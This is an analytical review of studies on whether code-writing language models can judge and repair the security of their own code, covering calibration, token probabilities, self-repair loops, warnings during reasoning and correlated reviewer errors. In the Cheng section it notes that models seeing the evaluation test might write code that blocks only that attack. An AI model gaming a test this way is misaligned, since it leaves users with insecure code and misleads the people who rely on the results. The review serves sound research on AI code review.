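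The study's results are also inconsistent. In its comparison of confidence in security with confidence in function, the ECE for stated security confidence is 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.16 for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. The main figures are 0.463, 0.254 and 0.414, supposedly for the same models, tasks and temperatures. Qwen's False Trust rate is 9.0% in one place and 38.3% in the other. The paper does not explain these differences, so the exact values are uncertain, but the models are overconfident in both sets of results.

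With either set, the ECE was higher for function than for security. The ECE for function was about 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.77 for Qwen. The researchers suggest that this is because security flaws are visible in the code, while a program may fail for reasons that don't appear there, such as a missing library. But the models also rated their code, on average, more than 90% likely to work and much less likely to be secure. Where most programs fail, lower ratings produce a smaller error even if they don't distinguish the programs that fail from those that pass.

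### Patching known flaws in larger projects

In a second experiment, Siddiq and colleagues used 125 tasks from AICGSecEval, which is based on real projects in C, Java, PHP and Python. The model received a description of a known vulnerability and up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code, and had to write a patch. It then rated how likely the patch was to be secure. The researchers labelled a patch secure if the project compiled and passed its tests, and the original attack no longer worked.

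| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure patches | 16.4% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| ECE, average of the four languages | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.734 |
| ECE, in the analysis of build failures | 0.661 | 0.891 | 0.601 |
| ECE, patches that compile | 0.499 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| False Trust rate | 83.2% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

GPT-4o-mini rated almost every insecure patch at least 0.8, so a review that skipped highly rated patches would have caught almost none of the insecure ones. The second and third rows should describe the same patches, but they differ by up to 0.17. Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.891 can't be an average over languages, since its ECE was no higher than 0.76 in any language.

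The researchers conclude that calibration gets worse in whole projects, partly because some patches don't compile. But the two experiments differed in task as well as project size. In the first, the model wrote new code without being told which weakness to avoid. In the second, it was told which flaw to remove, so its confidence was mainly about whether the repair had succeeded. A model may be overconfident about following an instruction without being equally overconfident about unknown flaws in new code. A fairer test would have the model add new features to the same projects, with no mention of a vulnerability.

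### Newer models and ordinary bugs

No published study seems to have measured how well confidence matches code security in the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is about whether code is correct rather than secure, and it comes from somewhat older models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult tasks from real software projects. A second agent using the same model then inspected each patch and the project, without running any tests, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

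| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These models were much more capable than GPT-4o-mini but still very overconfident, and their estimates hardly separated good patches from bad ones. By contrast, Khullar and colleagues found an AUC of 0.99 when models rated their own patches in a new conversation. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because the ones in this study require changes of 107 lines across four files on average, and a wrong patch of that size can look convincing.

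The agents did slightly better when they estimated their chances of success before seeing a patch, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences were not statistically significant. In one case, an agent gave itself a 45% chance because it would have to guess the name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches (11 and 12 percentage points), so it had only become more pessimistic. Claude's fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, which would be a real improvement, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

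### Why recalibration doesn't help much

If a model's ratings are too high, a developer can correct them. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a curve to ratings with known outcomes:

corrected rating = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* · *s* + *b*)))

Here *s* is the original score, and *a* and *b* are fitted numbers. As long as *a* is positive, the correction keeps the programs in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This made the estimates almost perfect by that measure, but no better at identifying the bad patches.

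In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) found a similar problem in models trained to detect vulnerabilities. They fine-tuned seven models on C functions from two open-source projects and tested 13 measures of uncertainty with three methods of recalibration. The models reached 60 to 64% accuracy. A useful measure would let the detector answer when it was likely to be right and pass the other functions to a person. Recalibration often improved the calibration scores without reliably improving the choice of which functions to pass on. The detectors still made confident mistakes, and the ECE could be low despite them because it averages over all predictions, including low-confidence ones that a developer would check anyway.

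Recalibrating a model's confidence can help estimate how many programs in a large batch are insecure. It requires programs already labeled secure or insecure, and the correction may not work for a new kind of task because the share of secure programs varies so much between tasks. A curve fitted to database queries could be badly wrong for file handling.

### Token probabilities as a security signal

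A model also has a kind of confidence that nobody has to ask for, the probability it gives each token as it writes. Researchers can average these over a program of *n* tokens to get its generation uncertainty:

uncertainty = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(token *t* given the earlier text)

Token probabilities measure how predictable a program is to the model. A predictable program may still be insecure, since an unsafe pattern may occur in thousands of projects and tutorials. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

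Token probabilities were already a weak guide to ordinary correctness in older models. Spiess and colleagues found that when the average token probability of a completed line was above 90%, only 52% of the lines passed their tests. For security, Siddiq and colleagues found that token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.80 with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, the worst of the four methods they tested. The average confidence was around 95%, and at temperature 0 every insecure program from Gemini had a confidence of at least 80%. Such high values are expected, because token probabilities aren't meant to estimate whether a program is secure.

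A fairer test is whether models tend to be more uncertain about insecure programs than secure ones. *SPLASH* measures this using only programs that work, and reports an AUC of 0.61 across 899 tasks, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.47 on CWEval and 0.40 on code edited by two small agents, so the models tended to be more certain about the insecure edits. Using only the type of weakness a task tests, without looking at the program, gave an AUC of 0.77.

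Uncertainty also did not help locate the flaw. The statement the model was least certain about was the vulnerable one in 5% of insecure programs, while a statement picked at random would be the vulnerable one in 9%. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a calculator that runs whatever expression the user types. The model was least certain about a list of forbidden words near the top, and much more certain about the dangerous call to `eval`.

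This is partly because models repeat their mistakes. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other working program the same model wrote for that task at the same temperature was also insecure. If a model nearly always writes the same unsafe statement for a prompt, seeing it write that statement again reveals almost nothing new about whether the program is secure. *SPLASH* includes a mathematical proof of this limit. But the proof covers only one prompt at a time, so a model could still be less certain on tasks where it tends to write insecure code. The AUC of 0.61 suggests this effect is small.

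The probability a model gives when asked whether code is vulnerable is a better signal than uncertainty. Given several working programs for the same task, some secure and some not, choosing the one with the lowest uncertainty found a secure program 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. Asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether each program was vulnerable and choosing the one with the lowest probability of "yes" found a secure program 74% of the time. But that model was usually judging other models' code. On its own code, the verdict succeeded 68% of the time and uncertainty 64%, a difference well within the margin of error for 87 comparisons.

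### Whether models find vulnerable code more likely

Researchers can also use token probabilities to compare two given versions of the same code. Melo, Reis and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (2026), did this for about 2,500 vulnerable pieces of code and their fixes, covering 25 weakness types. They used six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. They mainly report that the models are biased towards insecure code in about 92% of cases.

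The 92% figure combines three measures and includes any pair for which at least one measure favours the vulnerable version. Results differ widely between the measures.

| Measure | Secure version favoured |
|---|---|
| Total log probability of the code | 15 to 16% of pairs |
| Average log probability per token | 73 to 76% |
| Certainty about the next token | 72 to 76% |
| All three | 8 to 9% |

The total log probability is a sum of negative numbers, so it falls with every token. The fixed versions were 71 to 136 tokens longer on average, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, 75 extra tokens make the longer version 2⁷⁵ times less likely, regardless of what the added code does. Averaging the log probability per token removes this effect and reverses the result.

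Melo, Reis and colleagues argue that length does not explain their finding. For CodeLlama-7B, they report a correlation of only −0.078 between the difference in length and whether the model favoured the secure version, and no significant effect of length in a regression (p = 0.595). These results are hard to reconcile, because a correlation of −0.078 in 2,500 pairs would normally be highly significant. A weak correlation across all pairs also can't rule out an effect of length when most fixes add code. Comparing only pairs of equal length would be a better control.

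They also argue that total probability matters most because it determines which version the model will write. But a model generates one token at a time, without any comparison of the totals for two finished programs. It may start on the longer version because its next token is likely, even if that whole program has a lower total probability.

The per-token average is not good evidence of a preference for security either. Fixes often add routine checks, such as returning an error when a value is too large. These checks contain many predictable tokens, which raise the average even if the model has no information about the vulnerability.

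One of the study's examples avoids the length problem because the vulnerable and fixed versions are the same length. The fix, in a function from the numerical library NumPy, moves a size check so that it runs before some other code. DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable version a total log probability of −300.2 and the fixed one −305.1, making the vulnerable version about 135 times more likely. Establishing a general bias would take a collection of such pairs.

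Researchers could also directly measure which version the model is more likely to produce at the first token where they differ. The text is identical up to that point, so length has no effect. In the order lookup, for example, they could give the model the query up to `email = ` and compare the probability of a question mark with that of the quotation mark that begins the unsafe version.

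## Using a model's own judgment to repair or screen its code

A model's ability to recognise insecure code helps a developer only if it makes the code safer. A coding tool can ask the model to watch for flaws before it writes, send finished code back for repair, or use the model's verdicts to decide which code people should check. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on benchmarks rather than in everyday development.

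### Asking for secure code

In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (February 2026) measured how much a request for security changes cryptographic code. They gave seven models 150 Python tasks, such as encrypting a message and storing it, each in three versions. The neutral version asked for production-ready code. The secure version added specific requirements, such as a fresh random value for every encrypted message, and the insecure version suggested a risky shortcut. GPT-4o then searched the programs for 58 types of cryptographic flaw.

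It found at least one flaw in 74.2% of programs from the neutral prompts, 71.7% from the secure ones and 76.9% from the insecure ones. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 68.8% to 64.0% when the prompt asked for secure code, while GPT-5.1 Codex's stayed at about 74%. The secure prompts often removed the flaw they mentioned but left others. For example, a program might use a fresh random value as requested but still have no way to detect that someone has altered the message. The main measure doesn't capture these partial improvements because it counts a program with one flaw the same as a program with five.

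The rates are also high because the list of flaws is broad. It includes keeping a password in memory longer than necessary, which gives an attacker no immediate way in. Nobody attacked the programs, so these figures can't be compared with results from exploit tests.

Requests for security had larger effects in some studies that did use exploit tests. In the study by Wu and colleagues, one added sentence nearly doubled the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that both worked and was secure. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) told two open models that their code would run in production under strict security requirements, and told them to re-read their drafts and fix any weakness. On tasks where the models had previously written insecure code, the share of answers that worked and were secure rose from under 15% to around 60%. Selecting tasks that the models had failed exaggerates the gain,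 since some failures happen by chance. But 79 to 92% of the original answers to these tasks were insecure, so chance can't explain much of the gain.

The researchers then read the models' reasoning for all 187 answers that worked but were insecure despite the request. In 72% of them, the model had identified the potential vulnerability. Sometimes it decided against a defence because the task did not specify one, or because it assumed another part of the system would handle it. In other cases it wrote an incomplete defence. One program blocked requests to private network addresses but still followed redirects, which an attacker can use to reach those addresses.

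The 72% therefore combines two problems. A model that adds no defence has failed to act on a weakness it recognised, but a model that writes an incomplete defence may not detect that its code is still vulnerable. Han and colleagues don't report how common each problem was. The prompt also told the models to look for weaknesses, so the figure gives little evidence of what they detect unprompted.

### Warnings a model writes for itself

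Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, more directly separated recognizing vulnerabilities from avoiding them. Eight models, all now several generations old, read a Python task and listed five vulnerabilities the code might contain. Each model then wrote the code with its own list in the prompt and an instruction to avoid those flaws. CodeQL checked the programs for the weakness each task was likely to produce.

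Averaged over the eight models and three collections of tasks, the share of programs with that weakness fell by only 1.9 percentage points. GPT-4o did much better, with drops from 15.0% to 2.6%, from 25.6% to 13.2% and from 17.1% to 8.7%. GPT-3.5-turbo got worse on one collection, rising from 12.4% to 22.3%. The share of programs with a flaw of any type fell by 3.4 points on one collection and rose by about one point on the other two. (For one of those two, the study reports a rise of 9.4 points, which is the sum of the eight models' changes. The average is 1.2.)

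Results on the largest collection, which has 1,071 tasks, show why the models differed. The table groups these tasks by whether a model's list named the right weakness.

| Model | Tasks with the right weakness named | Flaw rate in those tasks | Flaw rate in the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 14.0% → 0.4% | 17.6% → 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58% | 7.2% → 1.0% | 8.5% → 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 48% | 6.8% → 3.5% | 12.6% → 9.5% |
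| CodeLlama 34B | 38% | 7.0% → 7.3% | 5.3% → 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 18% | 8.0% → 6.4% | 10.2% → 10.3% |

GPT-4o usually named the weakness and then almost always avoided it. CodeLlama 34B named the right weakness in 412 tasks but still wrote vulnerable code in them about as often as before (9.3% before, 9.0% after), so recognising the weakness was not enough for this model to avoid it.

GPT-4o also improved on tasks where its list missed the relevant weakness, so part of the benefit probably came from general caution. A comparison with a plain request for secure code would have shown how much the specific warnings added. The results include only flaws that CodeQL found, so a program that stopped working could be counted as an improvement.

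In another experiment, Yan and colleagues told the models which weakness each task might produce and how it might arise. The flaw rate fell by 4.4 and 7.1 percentage points on two collections, but by only 1.2 on the third, where the tasks came from real projects. On the collection with the largest drop, CodeLlama 7B's flaw rate was still 19.0%, while GPT-4o's was 8.3%. Better recognition of weaknesses would not have helped CodeLlama 7B on those tasks, because it had already been told which weakness to avoid.

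### Repair guided by the model's confidence

If a model gives its program a low chance of being secure, a tool could send the program back to the model for another attempt. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* tested this on 50 of its Python tasks, with 6,000 programs per model. The researchers first corrected each model's security ratings using results from the other 50 tasks. When a program's corrected rating was below 0.5, they returned the code to the model and gave it up to three attempts to fix any vulnerabilities without changing what the program did.

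| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged programs repaired | 1.0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Working programs broken | 69.1% | 7.3% | 69.8% |
| Secure share of all programs | 6.9% → 3.7% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 5.8% → 2.4% |

For two of the three models, there were fewer secure programs after the loop than before. The secure share of GPT-4o-mini's working programs rose from 23% to 30%, but only because the loop broke a larger share of the insecure programs than of the secure ones.

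Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the confidence filter correctly identified risky programs and that the results were limited by the models' ability to repair them. The evidence for the filter is weak. Between 85 and 94% of the programs counted as insecure, so flagging programs at random would have been right nearly as often. The corrected ratings also used counts of 16 risky patterns in the code, such as calls to `eval`, so they did not reflect the model's judgment alone.

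The type of repair mattered. Some flaws only need an added check, such as a limit on the length of an input. Others require a different function or library. Python's `pickle` format, for example, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the data. A typical failed repair would look like this:

```python
if isinstance(data, bytes) and len(data) < 10000:
    profile = pickle.loads(data)
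```

An attacker's file can easily be under 10,000 bytes, so the check achieves nothing. A real repair stores the profile in a format that holds only data:

```python
profile = json.loads(data)
```

No model repaired any flaw that needed a new function or library. The models kept the dangerous call and added superficial checks around it. For flaws that needed only a check, they succeeded in 0 to 3.2% of cases.

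The instruction to preserve functionality may have discouraged the larger changes, because a program that switches to JSON can no longer read its old `pickle` files. In a follow-up, the researchers told the models they could replace the dangerous function, and gave JSON as an example. GPT-4o-mini then removed 35% of these vulnerabilities and Gemini 42%, while Qwen still removed almost none. But at most 4.6% of any model's repaired programs were both secure and working.

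Some of this failure comes from the tests, which demand an exact result and rejected many repairs for reasons unrelated to security. When the researchers gave the models examples of secure code, 61 to 65% of the vulnerabilities disappeared, but only 0.4 to 3.3% of the programs also passed the functional tests. GPT-4o-mini mostly failed because of small differences in the output, such as a missing line break, which a developer could fix in seconds. But a program that crashes at once also resists attack, so the true rate of useful repairs lies somewhere between the two figures. Strict tests can't explain why the original loop failed completely on flaws that needed a new function, because the dangerous call was still in the code.

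### Repair when something else finds the flaw

Repair works much better when the model doesn't have to find the flaw. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, built a course-management website in PHP, JavaScript and Python that failed 26 security tests. ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each received one failing test at a time with the relevant code and wrote a patch. If the patch failed, the model got a second attempt with the test result and, where needed, more of the code.

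After one attempt, each model had fixed 8 of the 26 flaws without breaking anything else. After two, ChatGPT-5 had fixed 17 and GLM-5 had fixed 20. The feedback may not explain all of the improvement, since a second attempt or the extra code might have helped without it. Both models also saw the test used to evaluate their patches, so they could have written code that blocks that attack and little else.

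*Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026), from the same month, varied the size of the task. Given a single known flaw and the relevant files, both models usually succeeded on the first attempt. ChatGPT-5 also had to find and repair unnamed flaws in larger pieces of code. It succeeded on 13 of 15 parts of the website within four rounds, 9 of them in the first. It succeeded on the complete JavaScript website in the first round and on the Python one in the third, though the Python success is doubtful because the attack tests in that round ended with errors. It never succeeded on the complete PHP website.

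In all three PHP failures, the attacks stopped working, but so did some or all of the site's normal functions. In the larger tasks, the model has more code to handle than in the smaller ones and also doesn't know where the flaw is, so the study can't show which difference matters more.

Automatic tools can also detect the flaws. In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) gave two small models feedback on their code from a compiler, CodeQL and KLEE, a tool that explores many possible paths through a program. After up to three rounds, the share of programs with a CodeQL warning fell from 36.4% to 1.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and from 58.6% to 22.2% for CodeLlama-7B.

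These results look better than they are, because CodeQL both guided and evaluated the repairs. Neither figure includes flaws that CodeQL has no rule for, and a model can remove a warning by rewriting the line that triggered it without fixing the flaw. About 20% of DeepSeek-Coder's final programs did not compile, so at least 19% of all its programs counted as free of security flaws although they could not run.

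Yan and colleagues also had models repair code using CodeQL's findings, and again used CodeQL to check the results. GPT-4o's share of programs with any flaw fell from 41.3% to 13.2% on one collection. Having a model explain the findings itself sometimes hindered the repair. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote its own explanation of each warning before the repair, the share of its programs with the expected weakness rose from 27.3% to 34.6%. With CodeQL's plain message, the share fell to 25.6%.

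### Warning a model while it reasons

Many current models draft code in their reasoning before they answer. Han and colleagues' tool, SecReason, checks this draft one statement at a time. Some of its rules need only a single statement, such as one that turns off certificate checks. Others trace untrusted input through several statements and run when a function or block is complete. If a rule matches, the tool interrupts the model and inserts a warning that names the flaw, quotes the line and suggests a fix. The model then continues its reasoning.

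One example shows what such a warning can add. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to write code that builds a web address from a user-supplied prefix and a trusted domain. While reasoning, it noted that a prefix containing `#` or `?` would be invalid, but its code only rejected slashes and empty prefixes. With the prefix `evil.com#`, the code produces an address like `https://evil.com#.trusted.example`. A browser ignores everything after the `#` when choosing a server, so the request goes to `evil.com`. The model re-read its draft, decided that the check was sufficient and delivered the code unchanged.

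The table shows the share of answers that worked and were secure, on tasks where the models had written insecure code before.

| | Qwen, CWEval | Qwen, SecCodeBench | Gemma, CWEval | Gemma, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 14.4% | 10.8% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Request for security | 66.2% | 57.4% | 63.9% | 55.5% |
| Same warnings after the answer | 84.6% | 67.2% | 96.1% | 77.3% |
| Warnings during reasoning | 88.2% | 72.8% | 98.1% | 81.4% |

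The timing of the warning made a difference of 2 to 6 percentage points, though early warnings also saved a good deal of computation. Having an accurate warning mattered far more, but the experiment made accurate warnings easier to produce than they would be on new tasks, because a language model wrote the rules using insecure answers to the same tasks. Rules built from half of the tasks caught 97% of the flaws in that half but only 7% in the other half.

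Semgrep's standard rules caught 37% of the insecure programs, and about 60% of their warnings were correct. With these rules, 28% of Qwen's answers and 23% of Gemma's worked and were secure, up from 13% and 7% without help. These results are a better guide to how well the method would work on new tasks.

Removing the suggested fix from the warning lowered the share of answers that were both secure and working by 20 points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma, even though the warning still named the flaw and quoted the line. Much of the success therefore came from fitting a given solution into the code, which requires less security knowledge than finding one.

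The models' own judgment was more useful for rejecting false alarms. The researchers deliberately triggered warnings on secure code for 15 tasks and examined five of them more closely. When the warning came during reasoning, the models explicitly rejected it in 45% of cases and checked the suggested fix against their plan in another 38%. When the same warning came after the answer, as a request to fix the code, they accepted it in 75% of cases. Warnings after the answer raised the share of broken programs by 5 to 11 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for warnings during reasoning.

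### How false alarms add up

Most benchmarks contain far more vulnerable code than an ordinary project, and this changes how useful a warning is. REVA, the probe by Lbath and Amini, caught about 60% of vulnerable functions and flagged about 40% of fixed ones. In a project with 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable, these rates would give:

true alarms = 0.6 × 50 = 30

false alarms = 0.4 × 950 = 380

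precision = 30 / (30 + 380) ≈ 7%

A developer would have to read 410 functions to find 30 flaws, and would miss the other 20. In general, if a share π of the code is vulnerable, and the detector catches a share *r* of the vulnerable functions and flags a share *f* of the secure ones, then

precision = *r*π / [*r*π + *f*(1 − π)]

| Vulnerable share of the code | Vulnerable share of flagged functions | Vulnerable share of cleared functions |
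|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 27% | 14% |
| 75% | 82% | 67% |

The last row is close to the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where about three quarters of the working code was exploitable. A precision of 82% there is only 7 points higher than the 75% that flagging everything would give. In the project with 50 vulnerable functions, REVA would have to flag only about 3% of the secure functions, while still catching 60% of the vulnerable ones, for half its warnings to be right.

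The 40% may be too pessimistic for ordinary code. It comes from functions that once had a vulnerability, and a probe might flag far fewer functions that only format dates or add up prices. Measuring this would require running the probe on a whole project.

False alarms do more harm if a tool acts on them automatically. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, false warnings after the answer raised the share of broken programs by up to 10.7 percentage points. At that rate, 380 false alarms would break about 40 functions, more than the 30 vulnerable functions the detector found.

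### Ranking code for people to check

A tool can use the score only to decide which functions people read first, without labeling any of them safe or insecure. Siddiq and colleagues recommend using a model's confidence this way. Reviewers then read as many functions as they have time for.

The benefit depends on the AUC. If the risk scores of vulnerable and secure functions follow normal distributions with the same spread, REVA's rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.64. The table shows how many of the 50 vulnerable functions a team would find by reading the 100 functions with the highest scores.

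| AUC | Vulnerable functions found |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (random order) | 5 |
| 0.55 | 7 |
| 0.64 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 32 |

Even a weak probe could double the number of vulnerable functions the team finds in the same time, although 40 would still be among the 900 functions the team doesn't read. An AUC of 0.55 would hardly help. Kaddour and colleagues measured a similar AUC when coding agents judged whether patches were correct. Siddiq and colleagues' recommendation is reasonable in principle, but they haven't shown that security confidence ranks code better than chance.

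If the team eventually reads all the code, ranking it has almost no downside and helps the team find many flaws sooner. The danger is that people stop partway and treat the rest as checked.

### When the reviewer misses what the writer missed

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same flaws. If two reviewers each catch 70 of 100 flaws and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 70% of the 30 that the first missed, which leaves 9.

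Now assume that neither reviewer recognises 20 of the flaws. One of these might be the path check in the experiment by Sternfeld and colleagues that also accepted folders with similar names. A reviewer that considers this check safe will approve it every time. Both reviewers still catch 70 flaws, which is 87.5% of the other 80. Together they miss

20 + 80 × 0.125² ≈ 21

The second reviewer has reduced the number of missed flaws from 30 to 21, instead of to 9. If both reviewers miss a share *m* of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

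share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

In the example, *m* is 0.3 and ρ is about 0.58. If ρ is 1, the second reviewer adds nothing. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote, as Manolov and colleagues did with GPT-4o, reduces random errors but leaves these shared ones. They acknowledge that GPT-4o may also share errors with the GPT models whose code it judged.

The same problem can affect a single reviewer that shares the writer's gaps. The model had missed the vulnerability entirely in 28% of the 187 insecure answers that Han and colleagues examined, and it might well miss it again when reviewing its own code.

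A model from another company may have similar gaps. Yan and colleagues listed the ten most common weakness types in the code from each of their eight models, and the lists contained only 11 different types. However, all the models had the same tasks and CodeQL checked all the programs, which would make the lists similar in any case. Two models can also produce the same common weakness types and still miss different flaws when they review code. To measure ρ, researchers would have to give several reviewers the same labelled flaws and count how many both reviewers in each pair miss.

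### Comparing ways to review code

The table compares five ways to check a model's code. Its judgments about independence are partly inferred, because the studies above don't measure how often a reviewer and a writer make the same mistake.

| Reviewer | What it can miss | What it needs | Independence from the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new conversation | Dangers it doesn't recognise, and rules that only the project's owner knows | Ordinary access to the model | Lowest |
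| Different model | Gaps that both models share, and the same unstated rules | Access to a second model | Uncertain, probably higher |
| Probe on an open model | Flaws unlike those in its training data | The open model's weights and labelled code | Unknown |
| Static analyser | Flaws for which it has no rule | The source code | High if people wrote the rules |
| Exploit test | Attacks that nobody wrote a test for | A running program and a suitable test | High if the writer didn't also write the test |

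Wiryadi suggests using a probe on an open model to check code written by a commercial model. It is hard to judge how independent this check is, because the probe learns from repairs that people made but can only use differences that the open model represents.

Static analysers and exploit tests are the best complement to self-review because they don't depend on a model recognising the flaw. Their gaps are large, as Semgrep's 37% shows, but differ from those of self-review. Neither analysers nor tests can easily detect that a program reveals data it should withhold unless someone has specified who may see what. A model could suggest these access rules from the project's documentation, but a person would have to confirm them.

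It would be safer to run the available static rules and exploit tests on all the code, then use the model's judgment to decide which code people should review next. Running exploit tests on only the 410 functions that REVA would flag could confirm some of the 30 real flaws with almost no false alarms, but it would not cover the 20 flaws that REVA misses.
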